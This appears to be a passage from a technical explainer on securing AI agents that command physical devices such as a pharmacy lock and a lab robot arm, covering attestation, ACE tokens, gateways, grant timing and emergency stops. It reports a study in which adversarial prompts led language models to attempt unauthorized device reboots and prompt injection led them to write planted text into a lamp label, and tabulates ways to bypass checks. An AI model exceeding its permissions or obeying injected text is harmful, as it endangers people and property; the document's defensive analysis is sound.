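Attestation is still useful against a remote intruder. If the intruder replaces the agent's program, the new measurement won't match the expected one, and the lock or the authorization server can refuse. Evidence tied to the current connection also stops an intruder who copies the agent's long-term key and uses it from another machine. Attestation does little against an intruder who takes over the running program without changing anything the hardware measures.

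A dishonest cloud operator who controls only the host's software can switch the agent off or block its messages, but the shielded memory still protects the agent's program and keys. That protection is much weaker if an employee of the operator can open the server and attach equipment. TEE Anchor doesn't help in that case, because it relies on the same operator to vouch for the machine.

Someone with physical access to the machine can defeat the Intel systems that Chuang and colleagues attacked by spending less than $1,000, and can extract a program's keys on AMD's systems. A device that accepts evidence only from a list of approved processors will reject a stranger who does this to a server at home, but the owner of a server on the list can still fool it.

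That owner may be the courier. A courier that keeps a server in its own office has physical access to the hardware, and it may have a reason to run a cheaper agent than the one the pharmacist approved. The pharmacist would get better evidence from a server in a large cloud provider's data centre, because the courier can't touch that machine and the provider has little to gain from opening one storeroom.

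## Can small, offline and fast-moving devices carry out these checks?

The storeroom lock has a small processor, runs on batteries and gets a poor radio signal through a steel door. It could check the courier's commands itself, or leave that to a gateway elsewhere in the pharmacy or to the manufacturer's cloud service. The three views favour different places for the check. Under the permission view, an authorization server decides and the lock reads the result. Attestation needs a verifier, which usually runs in the cloud because somebody has to keep it up to date with new processors and software versions. Supporters of signed missions want the check as close to the bolt as possible.

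### Going around the check

| Where the check runs | What it covers | How an attacker gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| In the lock | Every command that reaches the lock's program, by any route | Replace the firmware, or open the casing and power the motor directly |
| In a gateway | Commands that pass through the gateway | Connect to the cable or radio link behind it |
| In the cloud | Commands sent through the cloud service | Use the lock's Bluetooth or service port, or break into the service |

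A check run in the cloud can use up-to-date records of withdrawn permissions and plenty of computing power, but a single break-in there can open every lock the service controls. A local gateway keeps working when the internet fails, and an attacker has to be near the building to target it. That rules out most thieves but not a dishonest employee.

A related problem is two programs commanding one instrument at the same time. To prevent it, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, prefer to put the control at the closest point that all the programs share. For a lock that accepts commands from a keypad, a phone app and a cloud service, that point is the lock's own firmware.

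### What fits on a small chip

The smallest chips have very little room for security code. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) describes processors that run at 1 to 16 MHz and have 4 to 16 kilobytes of data memory. These processors also can't isolate one part of their software from another, so a bug in the radio code could let an attacker alter the code that checks permissions.

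A somewhat larger chip can check signatures that should withstand quantum computers, which matters for a lock that may stay on a door for twenty years. *Low-Stack HAETAE for Memory-Constrained Microcontrollers* (2026) tests one such signature scheme on a 64 MHz chip with 256 kilobytes of memory. Checking a signature took about 2 million processor cycles, or 32 milliseconds, and just under 4 kilobytes of working memory. Making one took about 263 million cycles, or 4.1 seconds. A lock could therefore check the pharmacist's signature without a noticeable delay, but a driver would notice the wait if the lock had to sign its own reply.

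The TLS handshake is also large for a weak radio link. EDHOC, a newer handshake for small devices, needs only three messages. *EDHOC is a New Security Handshake Standard* (2024) cites measurements comparing it with DTLS 1.3, the version of TLS for connections that may lose messages. EDHOC's messages were 7.75 times smaller, and it needed up to four times less memory.

### OAuth for constrained devices

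*RFC 9200*, an IETF standard published in 2022 by Seitz, Selander and colleagues, adapts OAuth to devices like these. Its framework, ACE (Authentication and Authorization for Constrained Environments), replaces OAuth's text format with a compact binary one, in which the field name "audience", for example, becomes the number 5. One sample reply in the standard takes 72 bytes, compared with about 109 as text.

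The larger saving comes from giving most of the work to the authorization server. At the storeroom, the default arrangement would work like this:

1. The agent proves its identity to the pharmacy's authorization server and asks to unlock the storeroom. The server applies the pharmacist's policy.
2. The server creates a random key for this permission. It puts the key in the access token, encrypts it so that only the lock can read it, and sends the agent its own copy over a protected connection.
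3. The agent sends the token to the lock. The lock confirms that the token came from the server and takes out the key.
4. The agent and the lock use this key to authenticate each other and protect the command.
5. The lock compares the command with the permission in the token and moves the bolt.

The lock stores one long-term key, which it shares with the server. It doesn't need a list of agents or a way to examine a courier's certificate. It can check the token offline, and the standard includes ways to limit how long a token stays valid when the lock has no accurate clock.

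The server knows the key in every token, so an intruder who controls the server can impersonate any agent. The agent can instead create its own key pair and have the server put only the public key in the token, but then the lock has to do the slower public-key calculations. When an agent arrives without a token, ACE also lets the lock reply with the address of its authorization server. Seitz and colleagues don't specify how the agent should confirm that the address is right, so a fake lock could direct the agent to a fake server.

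Aragon, Tiloca and colleagues (2018), in *ACE of Spades in the IoT Security Game*, measured an early version of ACE on a device with 32 kilobytes of memory. They tried several ways to set up a protected connection:

| Arrangement | Access token | Messages to and from the device |
|---|---|---|
| ACE without the protected connection | 172 bytes | 211 bytes |
| The server supplies the connection's keys | 283 bytes | 322 bytes |
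| A shared key, followed by a handshake | 305 bytes | 344 bytes |
| Certificates, followed by a handshake | 931 bytes | 970 bytes |

The totals leave out the handshakes. The device's radio standard allows at most 127 bytes per transmission, so the request with certificates needs at least eight transmissions, compared with three when the server supplies the keys. Aragon and colleagues note that losses are more likely with larger messages, and each loss uses time and battery power. For comparison, *Streamlining Plug-and-Charge Authorization for Electric Vehicles with OAuth2 and OIDC* (2025) reports an average of 8,686 bytes per authorization with ordinary OAuth. That figure covers a longer procedure in which a driver gives consent, so only part of the difference is due to ACE.

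ACE can also use OSCORE, which protects a command all the way from the agent to the lock, even when a gateway or cloud service forwards it.

### A lamp behind a bridge

*Device Context Protocol*, a May 2026 paper by Dongxu Yang, instead gives the device almost nothing to check. A program called the Bridge, which runs on a separate computer, issues tokens that list what an agent may do and for how long, and authenticates each token with a secret key. The Bridge checks the token and the command's values before it sends anything to the device, which treats every message it receives as having passed these checks.

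On an ESP32, a popular chip for connected gadgets, the protocol used an extra 27.6 kilobytes of program memory and 0.6 kilobytes of data memory. But the complete lamp program used 22.7 kilobytes of data memory, so that build wouldn't fit on the smallest chips. A typical command takes 19 bytes. A command and its reply took 15.60 milliseconds, compared with 15.59 for a similar connection without the checks.

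Yang tested the checks on a lamp's three functions, which set its brightness, change its text label and reboot it. Five language models received 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 calls. Yang ran the calls through the checks of four protocols. The models tried to reboot the lamp 138 times without permission. The Bridge and a conventional web interface with OAuth scopes rejected all 138 calls. The Model Context Protocol and a version of it for small devices let them all through because their descriptions of the lamp's functions don't include the caller's permissions.

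The tie with OAuth suggests that the result depends on having a permission for each function, whichever protocol carries it. The test was also unlikely to come out differently, since the Bridge only had to detect that "reboot" was missing from a list.

Prompt injection was a harder case. It produced 160 calls, and in 153 of them the model wrote the planted text into the lamp's label. The Bridge rejected 125 of the 160, or 78%. (A caption in the paper gives 50%, which matches an earlier run with fewer calls.) Bad text on a lamp does little harm, but it becomes a planted instruction for any other agent that later reads the label.

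All the prompts were adversarial, so the test doesn't measure how often the Bridge would refuse legitimate commands. The models came from four Chinese companies, and Yang left the leading American models for later work. The tokens are as coarse as plain OAuth scopes. The test included no attacks on the link between the Bridge and the lamp. Someone who connects to that link can reboot the lamp without a token unless the owner has turned on an optional code that authenticates each message. A lock would need this code, which adds 16 bytes.

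### Gateways at an X-ray laboratory

The Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago, uses AI agents to operate some of its instruments. Du and colleagues, who work there, treat an agent as an operator who can make mistakes and don't rely on it to enforce safety limits. They recommend a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default, the gateway lets the agent read a named set of values, such as motor positions, but not change them. Staff then allow changes only to the settings that a particular task needs.

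The agent can't remove these limits by rewriting its own code or opening a new connection, because it has no access to the gateway's configuration. The gateway can also log and rate-limit the agent's requests. Du and colleagues would put limits on speed, travel and exposure in the instrument's firmware or control software where possible, so that a forbidden request fails before it reaches the hardware.

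One connection already in use at the facility passes agents' requests to a program that carries out one operation at a time. If an agent tries to move a motor during a scan, the program rejects the request. But it can't detect a person moving the motor by hand or a second program connecting directly to the control system. It also relies on the agent's own software to ask for approval. If a laboratory installs the connection and forgets to turn on approvals, the agent will move equipment without review.

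### What governments advise

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies wrote for operators of critical infrastructure, but their definition of operational technology includes systems that control access to buildings, so it would cover the storeroom lock.

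Their firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also tell operators to limit an AI system's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to test whether the system responds quickly enough. They prefer that the plant send data to the AI system, directly or through an intermediary, so that the AI system has no permanent access to the plant. If the AI system fails, the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Logs should identify the AI system separately from ordinary users and machines.

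This is sensible advice, and the facility's gateway follows much of it, but it doesn't include a method a lock manufacturer could use to verify an agent's command. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* followed in April 2026. The trade publication 24x7 reports that it covers physical access control and takes account of old equipment and safety requirements. ASD's ACSC, the Australian cybersecurity centre, and its partners have published separate guidance on AI agents, but it concerns ordinary IT systems.

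### A control loop of four milliseconds

Suppose a laboratory's agent directs a robot arm that moves vials, and the arm's controller reads its sensors and adjusts its motors every 4 milliseconds. The controller doesn't have time to ask a server about each adjustment. *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) reports an average of 18.4 milliseconds for a permission check on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small general-purpose computer, and 422.8 milliseconds for a check in the cloud. The cloud figure is based on a modelled congested long-distance connection, not a measured one. Producing and checking attestation evidence can take over a second on some servers.

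The laboratory therefore has to grant authority for a bounded stretch of movement. For example, the arm may move anywhere above one bench, at up to 0.25 metres per second, for the next second. The controller checks every motor adjustment against these limits, which takes only a few numerical comparisons, while it requests the next grant. A signed mission like those AuthGuard-R uses could supply the limits. The agent can obtain an attestation result in advance, as in the passport model, so the arm doesn't have to wait for one.

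If the laboratory withdraws permission just after issuing a grant, the arm can still travel at most

d = vT + v²/(2a)

where v is its top speed, T the length of the grant and a its braking deceleration. The first term is the distance it covers before the grant ends, and the second is its braking distance. With braking at 2 m/s², and grants long enough for the controller to try a renewal twice, the result is:

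| Check needed for each renewal | Time | Control loops in that time | Length of grant | Furthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission check on a nearby computer | 18.4 ms | about 5 | 0.1 s | 4 cm |
| Modelled check in a distant cloud | 422.8 ms | about 106 | 1 s | 27 cm |
| New attestation evidence from a slow server | 1,360 ms | 340 | 3 s | 77 cm |

The controller needs only a timer. If it starts the timer when it requests a grant, network delays shorten the grant and never extend it.

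A nearby gateway is the best place to renew these grants, because an error of 4 centimetres is tolerable on a laboratory bench, but a device that is off by 77 centimetres may reach a person. Slower equipment has time for a check before every action. In *Nexus* (2026), a system from the company Nexilume, an agent's permissions last for one task, and the system checks them again as the agent works. In six tests, the researchers withdrew permission after the agent had read some data, and the system blocked the next write every time. The mechanism is simple and would suit a lock, though six tests are few.

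A short grant limits how long a hijacked agent can act, but it doesn't make the permitted movements harmless. The arm can knock over a solvent bottle on the bench in well under a second, so the region in the grant has to exclude the bottle.

### Refuse or continue?

A check can fail because the answer is no or because no answer arrives, and an attacker can cause the second kind of failure by jamming the radio or cutting a cable. This lets the attacker avoid the check if the device carries on without an answer, or halt the device if it is designed to stop.

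The best response is usually to refuse new commands and bring any action already under way to a planned end:

| Device | New commands | Action already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Storeroom lock | Refuse | Relock on its own timer |
| Robot arm holding a load | Refuse | Brake and keep holding the load |
| Drone | Refuse | Land, or follow a stored route home |
| Cooling pump | Refuse changes | Keep running at the last safe setting |

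The pump example shows why "stop everything" is a poor general rule. Installers have to choose each device's safe state in advance and store it on the device, because the device may be offline when it needs to enter that state.

The agent also has to handle missing replies carefully. If it sends "unlock" and receives no reply, the door may be open or shut. Du and colleagues advise checking what happened before sending such a command again. Repeating "unlock" might only unlock the door needlessly, but repeating "dispense one dose" could harm a patient. In the *Nexus* tests, tasks interrupted by a crash repeated six operations each. Keeping a record of completed operations prevented all the repeats and added about 0.9 seconds per task.

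### Why anyone should be able to stop the machine

An emergency stop shouldn't require a token, a certificate or a working network. The person who sees the robot arm moving towards a colleague may be a cleaner with no account. The agent's token may expire while the arm is moving, or the laboratory may revoke it because somebody hijacked the agent. If the arm accepts stop commands only from senders with a valid token, an agent that loses its token can no longer move the arm or stop it.

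The stop therefore needs its own path to the motors and brakes, such as a button wired to a safety circuit that the agent's software can't override. Feng and colleagues call the physical layer of sensors, motors and power the last line of defence against physical harm. At the Advanced Photon Source, the operator can override the agent immediately, and the agent can't override the systems that protect the machine.

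A device that accepts a stop command from anyone will accept some false ones. This is reasonable for a button in the room, because a prankster has to be there to press it. But if anyone on the internet could send a stop command, an attacker could shut down a laboratory repeatedly, so remote stops should require credentials separate from the agent's. Restarting should always require authorization, so releasing the button shouldn't set the device moving again.

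The equivalent on the storeroom door is the inside handle. It must let out a pharmacist who is inside when the door relocks, even if the battery is dead and every permission has expired.
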